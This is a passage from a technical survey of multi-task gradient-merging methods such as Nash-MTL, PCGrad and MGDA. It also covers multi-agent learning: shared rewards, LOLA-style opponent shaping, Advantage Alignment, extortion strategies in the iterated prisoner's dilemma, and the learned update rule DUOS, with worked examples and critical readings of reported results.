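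Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each update as a bargain between the tasks. An agreement is a vector Δ of limited length, which the optimiser subtracts from the parameters, and without an agreement the parameters stay where they are. Task i gains gᵢ·Δ, the amount by which its loss falls to first order. Their method, Nash-MTL, follows John Nash's bargaining rule and maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

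1. If every gain is positive, a longer step would increase them all, so the best step has the maximum length.
2. The gradient of the sum of logarithms is Σ gᵢ/(gᵢ·Δ). At the best step it points the same way as Δ, since otherwise turning Δ slightly would raise the sum.
3. Apart from its length, Δ is therefore Σ αᵢgᵢ with αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δ). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

GᵀGα = 1/α

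Here G has the gradients as its columns, and 1/α means the reciprocal of each entry. The derivation assumes that no gradient is a combination of the others. In the example, α is about (1.34, 1.20). If we multiply the second loss by ten, its α falls to a tenth and the step doesn't change:

| Rule | Combined gradient | With the second loss multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.5, 1) | (−4, 10) |
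| PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | (0.8, 10.4) |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | (0.74, 0.44) |
| Nash-MTL | (0.74, 1.20) | (0.74, 1.20) |

One program computes this bargain from all the gradients, so refusal and hidden information can't arise. But the bargain covers only the next step, not the final result. Suppose training on the effort example starts at a = 0 and b = 1, where the losses are 1 and 5. Small Nash-MTL steps never raise either loss, so training can't end at the equal compromise, a = b = 1, where the first loss is 2. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) lets the designer favour some tasks by multiplying each logarithm by a weight.

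Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on QM9, a set of chemistry tasks, and compared its errors with those of networks trained separately for each task. The errors were 178% higher on average with the plain sum, 126% higher with PCGrad, 121% higher with MGDA and 62% higher with Nash-MTL. They were 78% higher with a simple baseline that, like Nash-MTL, is unaffected by the scale of the losses. Most of the improvement over the plain sum may therefore come from correcting for scale, which doesn't require a bargaining rule.

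### Comparisons with a weighted sum

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether such methods help at all. One of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), compared the plain sum of the losses with MGDA, PCGrad and several other special optimisers. All methods had the same training procedure, including standard protections against overfitting. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. No special optimiser consistently did better than the plain sum.

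Yu and colleagues had reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points from PCGrad in reinforcement learning. In the robot tests of Kurin and colleagues, the plain sum performed as well as PCGrad once they stored more past experience and normalised the rewards differently. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. On the photographs, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum because it computed a separate gradient for each of the 40 attributes.

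Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimisers work partly by preventing overfitting. MGDA, for example, can stop at any Pareto stationary point, even if the summed loss could still fall, which has an effect similar to early stopping. They present this as only a partial explanation and don't rule out problems where the plain sum does worse.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, with between 10% and 90% of the examples in French. The results formed a trade-off curve, and the results of every special optimiser they tried fell on the same curve. In most runs, the special optimisers barely changed their weights during training, so they behaved much like methods with fixed weights.

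When Romanian replaced Chinese, the model had about 41 million French examples but only 610,000 Romanian ones. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results in both languages. The special optimisers used nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have found improvements that weren't there. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting all three rates together changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore isn't enough to show that a new method is better. Computing separate gradients for the two languages slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers slowed training about as much, but it improved both translations.

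### When no weights reach the compromise

If all the losses are convex, each Pareto optimal point can be reached with some choice of weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that a weighted sum can miss the balanced compromises in that case. The paper studies a linear network with one shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest loss at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete for them.

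Suppose three tasks share one unit. The ideal predictions for the tasks vary equally, and any two of them have a correlation of −¼. By the formula of Hu and colleagues, one balanced model explains 36% of the variation in every task. Three lopsided models each explain 62.5% of the variation in two tasks and none in the third, and each leaves out a different task. Together, the lopsided models explain an average of 41.7% of the variation in each task. Whatever the weights, at least one of them therefore has a better weighted total than the balanced model, so no weighted sum selects the balanced model even though it is Pareto optimal.

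This can't happen in the linear network with only two tasks, which may be why Xin and colleagues didn't see it in their translation experiments. Hu and colleagues report that, on a real dataset, special optimisers found balanced solutions that no weighted sum reached. They also propose randomisation as a remedy. In the example, picking one of the lopsided models at random for each prediction would explain 41.7% of every task on average, more than the balanced model does.

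A larger network reduces the competition between objectives but may need more data. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, prove that this need is sometimes unavoidable. For yes-or-no classification scored by the error rate, the number of labelled examples has to grow with the complexity of the larger model, even if the learner already knows the best classifier for each task. With squared error and some other common losses, unlabelled examples, which are easier to obtain, can supply the extra data.

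### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AutoScale* (2025) uses a weighted sum of the objectives but sets the weights using measures from optimisers designed for multi-task learning, such as how similar the tasks' gradients are in length and direction. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that Muon, an alternative to the widely used Adam optimiser, handles several tasks well by itself. The results of comparing merging rules may therefore depend on which optimiser applies the merged gradient.

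*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* found large gains in some cases. A version of MGDA that normalises the gradients reduced the FID of an image generator from 79.0 to 46.6. In a molecule modification task, the share of molecules that met all three targets rose from 23.5% to 54.1%. But in image classification, most of the gain came from giving rare and common classes equal weight in an ordinary sum. Another merging rule, UPGrad, improved a model with five objectives but worsened a similar one with three. Running time increased by 2% to 64%.

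Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, train one network to produce many compromises between objectives. For each batch of data, the program draws random weights for the objectives, feeds them into the later layers and minimises the weighted loss. A user can choose the weights after training. Celik and colleagues report better results than both ordinary training and specialised multi-task optimisers, with about as much computation as training with a single loss. They describe the earlier and later layers as players in a game, but both have the same loss, so neither gains at the other's expense.

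No merging rule has proved best across all these problems. The gains on molecules and images are large enough to take seriously, but the 2022 studies are a good reason to compare any new rule with a carefully tuned weighted sum.

### A generator with several discriminators

In the multi-discriminator GAN of Albuquerque and colleagues, each discriminator sees a different random projection of the images, and the generator receives a loss from each one, l₁ to l_K. The rule that gave them the best balance between image quality and computation minimises

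−Σ log(η − lₖ)

where η is a number larger than any of the losses. This is equivalent to maximising a Nash product, with η as the loss that each objective would have without an agreement. The slope of each term is proportional to 1/(η − lₖ), so the generator concentrates on the discriminators it fools least. With η = 3 and losses of 1 and 2, the larger loss gets twice the weight of the smaller one.

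Only the generator's update is multi-objective optimisation. Each discriminator still has its own parameters and loss and learns to reject the images that the generator is trained to get accepted, so the system remains a game between the generator and the discriminators. If the designer merged the discriminators' losses into the same update, all the networks could lower their losses with recognisable fakes such as grey squares.

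### Sharing rewards between separate agents

Separate agents can also have a common objective, such as the sum of their losses. In the effort example, each agent would then choose an effort of 1. Each would still control its own parameters, but would not gain by reducing its effort.

Agents can also share only part of their losses. Suppose each minimises (1 − s) times its own loss plus s times the other's. Setting the slope of this weighted sum to zero gives each agent an effort of 2s, so the agents make no effort at s = 0 and reach the equal compromise at s = ½. With s = ¼, each effort is 0.5 and each loss is 2.5, compared with 4 for selfish agents and 2 at the compromise.

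*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) studies which outcomes such sharing can produce. It uses the effort example at half the scale and lets each agent hand over a different fraction, as long as the total loss stays the same. Sharing can then move both efforts below the equal compromise or both above it, but not one above and the other below. This excludes a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, which a single optimiser chooses when three quarters of the weight is on the first loss. Agents can reach that outcome only if the designer also discards some of the losses.

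Sharing losses doesn't help in the game with losses xy and −xy. Any division that preserves their total leaves the agents with losses cxy and −cxy for some number c, so they still circle the equilibrium or, if c is zero, stop learning.

Kwon and colleagues also let a program adjust the shares in a traffic simulation with four drivers. Opening an extra road raises the average journey time from 65 to 80 minutes if every driver takes the fastest route. This is Braess's paradox, a social dilemma in which selfish choices slow everyone down. The program reduced the average journey time most when its target included equal journey times as well as short ones, even though the average doesn't measure equality.

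### Altruistic Gradient Adjustment

An agent can take its own loss into account without a fixed sharing fraction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call their method Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). The agents move against

ξc + λ(ξ + Hcᵀξc)

Here ξc is the gradient of the collective loss, usually the sum of the agents' losses, and ξ lists each agent's slopes for its own loss. Hc is the table of second derivatives of the collective loss, so the last term points towards larger values of ‖ξc‖². Moving against it helps the agents settle where the collective loss is flat. Writing h for Hcᵀξc, the method gives λ the same sign as

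(ξc·h)(ξ·h + ‖h‖²)

In the effort example with equal efforts, the adjusted slope for each agent is (4a − 4) + λ(18a − 16). If λ stayed at 1, the agents would stop at an effort of about 0.91, because their selfish slopes pull them back from the compromise. Once the efforts pass 8/9, the sign rule makes λ negative. This subtracts the selfish slopes, so each agent moves against its own interest and the efforts continue to 1.

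Li and colleagues first tested AgA on a public goods game. Each of two players has a budget of 1 and decides how much to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.75 from that contribution. The players' combined payoff is 2 if neither contributes and 3 if both contribute everything. After up to 100 learning steps, the average combined payoff over 50 runs was 2.32 for selfish learners, 2.81 for learners that followed the collective gradient and 2.90 for AgA.

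AgA's small lead over the collective gradient is probably due to speed, because the combined payoff rises with every contribution and both methods should eventually approach 3. AgA needed fewer than half as many steps, but each step took over two and a half times as long, so its total running time was slightly longer, at 1,035 milliseconds compared with 910.

The next tests used two video games designed as social dilemmas, with five agents in each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears pollution from a river, but the agents who stay in the orchard collect the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so agents who pick too many leave less for everyone later. AgA's total reward in Cleanup was 105, about 56% above the next best method, which adds a share of the group's reward to each agent's own. In Harvest, AgA beat the next best method by about 34 points.

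Each of these averages comes from only three runs. Li and colleagues also included a term for equal rewards in AgA's collective loss, so part of the improvement may come from the objective rather than the update rule.

The largest test was a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, with ten units against eleven computer-controlled enemies. Li and colleagues rewarded each unit for the damage it did and penalised it for dying, so each unit had a reason to let others take the risks. AgA won 93% of the battles, and the next best method won 69%.

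### The costs of a common objective

All these methods require someone who can set every agent's objective. A company can do this for its own warehouse robots, but competing firms would each have to accept a change that benefits the others. Kwon and colleagues make the same point about drivers, who want to shorten their own journeys rather than the city's average. AgA also requires training the agents together, although they can act separately afterwards.

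A group reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Suppose five agents' rewards vary independently and equally, and one agent's action changes only that agent's reward. The group total changes by the same amount, but its variance is five times that of the agent's own reward. The agent therefore needs about five times as many trials to detect the effect from the group total as from its own reward. With 100 agents, it would need about 100 times as many.

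Agents trained on the group's total may also cooperate with outsiders who exploit them. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the total against a defector is 5 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. An agent that maximises the total therefore cooperates and gets 0, while the outsider gets 5. The GRIM strategy would stop cooperating after the outsider's first defection.

Sharing less doesn't necessarily solve this. An agent that puts 30% of the weight on the other's payoff still cooperates with a defector, because it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 1. It also takes advantage of a cooperator, because it then values defecting at 3.5 and cooperating at 3.

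### Agents that each have several objectives

Some agents must balance several objectives of their own while dealing with other agents. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, classify such systems by whether the agents receive the same rewards and whether they serve the same interests. If they share both, the designer can prepare a policy for each possible preference, as with a single optimiser. If they serve different interests, the appropriate solution is usually an equilibrium. A designer who wants the best overall result for self-interested agents may be able to add payments that change their incentives.

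Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, give the example of traffic lights at two neighbouring junctions. Each controller has two objectives: to let many cars through and to treat its queues fairly. Cars that leave one junction join the queues at the other, so the trade-offs open to one controller depend on what the other does. In a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, as in the games that Ismaili studied, each agent's behaviour is Pareto optimal for its own objectives, given what the others do.

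Lin and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent maximises a weighted sum of its objectives, with all the weights positive. The converse also holds. Weighted sums cover all these equilibria because agents may randomise and their rewards are averaged. For example, with the loss pairs (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0), no weights select the middle pair, but tossing a coin between the other two gives average losses of (2, 2), which are lower than (3, 3) on both objectives.

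Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the user cares about the average over many runs or about each outcome, a distinction Rădulescu and colleagues make. A coin toss doesn't help a user who needs both losses to be at most 3 in every run.

A Pareto–Nash equilibrium resolves the trade-offs among each agent's own objectives, but the compromise between agents can still be poor. For example, if each agent has only one objective, a Pareto–Nash equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is one.

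## Experiments on agents that anticipate each other's learning

Competing firms have little reason to replace their agents' objectives with a common one. Their agents would have to learn to cooperate while each still maximised only its own reward. Researchers usually test this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

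### Naive learners

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each agent a strategy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Such a strategy can express both constant defection and tit-for-tat. Their payoffs were each 2 lower than those above, which doesn't change the incentives. With the 2 added back, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 per round over 50 runs, so they defected almost all the time.

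The folk theorem guarantees that this game has cooperative equilibria, but a naive learner rarely starts where cooperating is worthwhile. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(p − q). Foerster and colleagues discounted each later round by a factor of 0.96, so cooperating is worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than about 0.52. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens about 11% of the time. A learner that starts to defect regardless of what the other player does also removes that player's incentive to cooperate.

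### LOLA's extra term

Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates so as to steer what another agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced it with a learning rule called LOLA, after the title of their paper. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected total rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ their parameters. The first agent's update follows in three steps:

1. The agent assumes that the other will take one naive step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the other's learning rate. It tries to maximise its own reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
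2. If the step is small, this reward is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂·∇₂V₁.
3. The other agent's step depends on θ₁, because its slopes depend on how the first agent behaves. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁

A naive learner uses only ∇₁V₁. A learner that anticipates the other agent's learning adds a term, which is the product of how much its own parameters change the gradient the other agent follows and how much the other agent's parameters affect V₁.

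For example, suppose the second agent cooperates in a share q of the rounds, and the first repays each act of cooperation in the next round with probability r. Over a long game, their average payoffs are

- first agent: 2q − rq
- second agent: 2rq − q

Repaying reduces the first agent's payoff, so a naive learner lowers r. Once r is below ½, the second agent loses by cooperating and lowers q, and both end up defecting. With LOLA, the first agent's slope in r is −q + 2η(2 − r). At r = 0.2, q = 0.5 and η = 0.5, this is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so the agent raises r. The second agent then learns to cooperate, and the pair can settle at r = q = 1, where each gets 1.

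The same extra term can produce fair cooperation or exploitation, depending on η. With η = 0.4, the first agent stops at r = 0.75, which is still enough to keep the second agent cooperating. The first agent then gets 1.25 per round and the second only 0.5.

LOLA has no effect in the effort example, because neither agent's effort changes the other's slope in its own effort. LOLA can only shape an agent whose best direction depends on what the agent using LOLA does. In the game with losses xy and −xy, LOLA's extra term is the same inward pull as in symplectic gradient adjustment. Consistent with this, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents settled at the equilibrium of matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which naive learners did not converge.

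In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round, and the probability that they played tit-for-tat was 81%. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to 0.83. Foerster and colleagues also compared the learning rules against each other. The table gives the average payoff per round, again with 2 added, of an agent using the rule on the left:

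| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA agent** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An agent gains by switching to LOLA whichever of the two learning rules the other agent uses, so the choice of rule is not a dilemma, even though the game is.

The Coin Game is a harder test, in which two agents, one red and one blue, move around a small grid and collect coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour. Real competitors would usually have to do this, since they can't inspect each other's networks.

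### When both agents use LOLA

Each LOLA agent treats the other as a naive learner, which is false if both use LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies the consequences in the Tandem game, where one agent chooses x, the other chooses y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners can settle anywhere on the line x + y = 1, for instance at x = y = ½, where both losses are 0. Each agent would benefit if the other lowered its number, and a LOLA agent raises its own because it expects the other to lower its number in response. When both do this with η = 0.1, they end up at x + y = 1.25, and both losses rise to about 0.31. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

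One possible correction is for each agent to assume that the other uses LOLA. But then each should assume that the other is making this assumption too, and so on. In the Tandem game with a learning rate of 1, each further level of anticipation makes the moves larger. At x + y = 1, a naive learner stays put, a LOLA agent moves by 4, and agents at the next two levels move by 12 and 28. Willi and colleagues avoid this regress by training a neural network to find a pair of updates in which each agent correctly anticipates the other's update.

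Consistent updates converged over a wider range of learning rates, but the arrogance remained. In the Tandem game, any linear pair of consistent updates preserves at most one of the points where naive learners come to rest, so the false belief was not the only cause of the problem. *Stable opponent shaping*, a variant that *LOQA* (2024) describes, mixes LOLA with a rule under which an agent predicts the other's step but does not try to influence it. This guarantees better convergence but keeps the false belief.

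LOLA agents cooperate only if their assumed influence on each other is large. All the methods that Willi and colleagues tried in the iterated prisoner's dilemma learned to defect when the assumed learning rate was only 0.03. Similarly, in the example with r and q, the second agent ends up cooperating in only 9% of rounds at η = 0.03 with small enough steps.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed the imagined learning step. They assume that the other agent tries to maximise its own reward and chooses actions more often the higher their expected reward. An agent can then shape the other's behaviour by changing how much reward the other's actions bring.

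The method uses advantages, which measure how much better a choice turns out than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ × S(t) × A₂(t)

where S(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t

A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, γ discounts over time, and β sets the strength of the shaping. S(t) is positive if earlier rounds went better than expected for the agent, with recent rounds counting most. The agent wants the other to repeat whatever it did in those rounds, so it now favours actions that benefit the other. If S(t) is negative, it favours actions that harm the other:

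| Earlier rounds for the agent | Action that benefits the other | Action that harms the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than expected** | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |
| **Worse than expected** | becomes less likely | becomes more likely |

The table shows only the effect of the extra term, which the agent's own advantage may outweigh. Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and an action would give the agent an advantage of −0.5 and the other agent an advantage of 1. If the agent's advantage was 1 in each of the two previous rounds, S is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 ≈ 1.04, so the agent learns to take the action. If its advantage was −1 in both rounds, the total is about −2.04, and it learns not to take it.

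This rule resembles tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues report that, averaged over ten runs, their agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They also prove that LOLA's extra term is, under certain conditions, a similar product of the two agents' advantages, and that their own new term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. That makes the method stable, but the term therefore can't move two agents away from constant mutual defection once they are there.

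The result in the prisoner's dilemma has proved hard to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment, which has no released code, and none of their six runs passed their test. A detail missing from the published description could explain the failures. Other researchers have applied the method to larger problems, including training language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

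### A simulated market under climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of an economy over 100 years. Investors decide which companies to fund, and each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk for every company.

With the default settings, the simulation was hardly a dilemma. Even investors who cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental records barely changed the outcome. A dilemma arises when climate spending is effective enough to be worthwhile for the group, but not effective enough for each company to pay for it out of self-interest. Duque and colleagues created a dilemma by making spending 70 times as effective, so the results apply to this modified economy.

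Agents using Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and spent less on reducing risk. They waited to spend until risk was rising, and they shared the cost. PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did badly once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because each agent could not easily learn which of its own actions had helped. Advantage Alignment still worked with up to ten agents.

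However, all the companies using Advantage Alignment had the same parameters, and so did all the investors. Therefore, no company could learn a more selfish strategy than the others. The PPO agents in the main comparison had separate parameters, because sharing them made their results worse.

The method also has a bias towards cooperation. As agents improve early in training, their estimates of future reward lag behind, so most outcomes look better than expected and S tends to be positive. The formula then adds a positive multiple of the other agents' advantages to each agent's own. If βγS averages 1, this part of the update is the same as in training on summed rewards. Duque and colleagues argue that this bias, which fades as the estimates catch up, keeps the agents from settling into defection early. Part of the cooperation may therefore come from the agents temporarily sharing an objective.

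### Shaping over many matches, and extortion

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended this to 100 steps with a method called M-FOS, which treats the whole learning process as a game of its own. Each move in this larger game is a strategy for one complete match. After the match, the other agent learns from it, and M-FOS observes both strategies and chooses its next one. M-FOS aims to maximise its total reward over all the matches, so it can accept a loss in one match to influence later ones. It learns by trial and error and doesn't need a formula for how the other agent learns.

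Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS discovered extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner fixes the ratio between the two players' payoffs in its own favour but still makes it worthwhile for the other player to cooperate. With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, one such strategy is:

| Outcome of the last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
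|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, the extortioner's average payoff is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. Both average 0 if the other player always defects, but if the other player always cooperates, it averages 0.43 and the extortioner 1.29. A selfish learner therefore learns to cooperate, although the extortioner gets most of the benefit.

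M-FOS can push a naive learner's payoff even lower. In a reproduction by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS averaged about 1.5 and the naive learner about −0.2, less than it would get from mutual defection. Fixed strategies of the kind in the table can't produce this combination, because they would keep the payoffs in a ratio of three to one. M-FOS keeps changing its strategy while the naive learner is still adapting to the previous one.

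If two agents both used the strategy in the table, each agent's average would have to be three times the other's, so both would average 0. Yet Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS agents cooperated when trained against each other. The agents first trained against naive learners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explained this pattern in 2025 with a three-step account, which Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarise and then test:

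1. An agent that meets naive learners gains most by extorting them, which pulls it away from constant defection.
2. When two extorting agents meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both learn to do so.
3. Training therefore needs a mixture of opponents, because naive learners teach an agent to extort, and other shapers teach it to cooperate.

Earlier methods needed two kinds of agent, one that learned quickly and one that learned slowly enough to observe and shape it. Weis and colleagues argue that one agent can do both. Their agents are small neural networks that remember everything that has happened in the current game. This lets them adapt to an opponent during a game without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the parameters between games. Because each agent adapts quickly within a game, others can extort it, and the slower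 training between games lets it discover how to extort them.

Each game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy whose five probabilities were random. They weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from the opponent's moves. Each agent maximised only its own reward.

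Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, the network learned to predict how games would continue, simulated 15 rounds ahead for each possible move, and favoured moves with better predicted results. Both kinds of agent converged to cooperation over ten runs with different random seeds.

Two further experiments removed the need to work out who the opponent was. In one, agents were told at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and if it was a fixed strategy, they also saw its five probabilities. In the other, agents trained only against another learner. Agents fell back into mutual defection in both experiments. Removing the fixed strategies also changed the data used for the predicting agents' initial training, so for them that comparison altered two things at once.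 But the A2C agents, which had no such initial training, defected as well.

Weis and colleagues then tested the steps of the explanation separately. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and find a good reply within a single game. When they froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the extorting agent averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. With the predicting method, it averaged about 0.9, which was still more than its opponent got. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, first within games and then from one game to the next.

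This last step was less reliable with A2C, where some of the five pairs started to cooperate but later went back to defecting. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier learning method of Meulemans and colleagues, which has no released code. Their version learned to shape naive learners but failed to reproduce the cooperation from mixed training. The failure may be due to a fault in the reconstruction, and it is not a test of the agents of Weis and colleagues. Still, the explanation of how extortion turns into cooperation rests mainly on experiments by overlapping groups of researchers.

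### DUOS, a learned update rule

LOLA uses a hand-designed formula. In 2026, Lee and colleagues presented DUOS, which learns an update rule by meta-learning, which means training the learning process itself. A DUOS agent starts with a random strategy and plays a series of 20-round matches. After each match, a second network, which is the update rule, takes a summary of the agent's own experience and computes how to change each of the five probabilities. Meta-training adjusts this network so that the agent earns as much as possible over 100 matches, and the network then stays fixed. The trained rule has access to the other agent's moves but not to that agent's strategy, parameters or payoffs.

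The opponents in the main stage of training were copies of the agent (40%), naive learners (40%), agents that almost always cooperated (10%) and agents that almost always defected (10%). Six further rounds added opponents trained to exploit the current version of the rule.

Lee and colleagues used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. When DUOS played a naive learner, both at first cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. Over all the matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90, slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. To check whether DUOS had shaped the learner, they repeated the experiment with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so DUOS's earlier sequence of strategies must have taught it to cooperate.

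With the same rule, two copies of the DUOS agent both cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and in almost all rounds by the end. However, when copies met in meta-training, each received the average of their two payoffs instead of its own. That average is 3 if both cooperate and 2.5 if one defects, so defecting against a cooperating copy lowered an agent's reward. Training therefore rewarded cooperation between copies directly, as with the shared rewards in the previous section. The result doesn't show that agents with separate selfish objectives would have learned to cooperate.

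M-FOS provides better evidence on that question. Lee and colleagues trained pairs of M-FOS agents by gradually switching their opponents from naive agents to each other, and each agent received only its own reward. The pairs averaged 2.99 per round, when full mutual cooperation would give 3. Unlike in DUOS, though, these agents could see each other's strategies.

### Tournaments and transfer to other games

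DUOS had the highest average score of nine methods in a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives some of the average payoffs per round. The LOLA and POLA entrants estimate the other player's strategy from its moves. POLA is a later variant of LOLA. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), is a simplified version of M-FOS.

| Opponent | DUOS | Opponent's payoff |
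|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |

DUOS scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings but came first overall, because the ranking depended on total payoff. Much of its score came from matches against the naive learner, but it would still have come first without them, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. Both averages are below 2, the midpoint between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The methods seldom reached full cooperation with learners of a different design.

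DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played all five games, after adjusting for the games' different payoffs. It came second in matching pennies and third in the Coin Game, the most complex of the five. In the Coin Game, its rule could only scale the steps of an ordinary reinforcement learner up or down, and it learned to leave them almost unchanged, so there was no sign that it shaped its opponents there.

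DUOS played the other two games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries this alone gets nothing. DUOS came third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt. In tournaments without SHAPER, rules trained on each game outscored the transferred rule by 2.11 to 1.81 in Chicken and 3.67 to 3.42 in Stag Hunt.

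But the rule trained on Chicken was much easier to exploit. An opponent trained to exploit it gained 0.89 more per round than tit-for-tat did, compared with only 0.02 more against the transferred rule. The rule trained on Chicken swerves when an opponent keeps driving straight, which avoids crashes but rewards the opponent for not swerving.

The extra rounds of training against exploiters helped DUOS most in matching pennies, a zero-sum game, where the gain from exploiting it fell from 0.38 to 0.14. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is a social dilemma, the gain fell from 0.11 to 0.08, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

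### Dependence on training opponents

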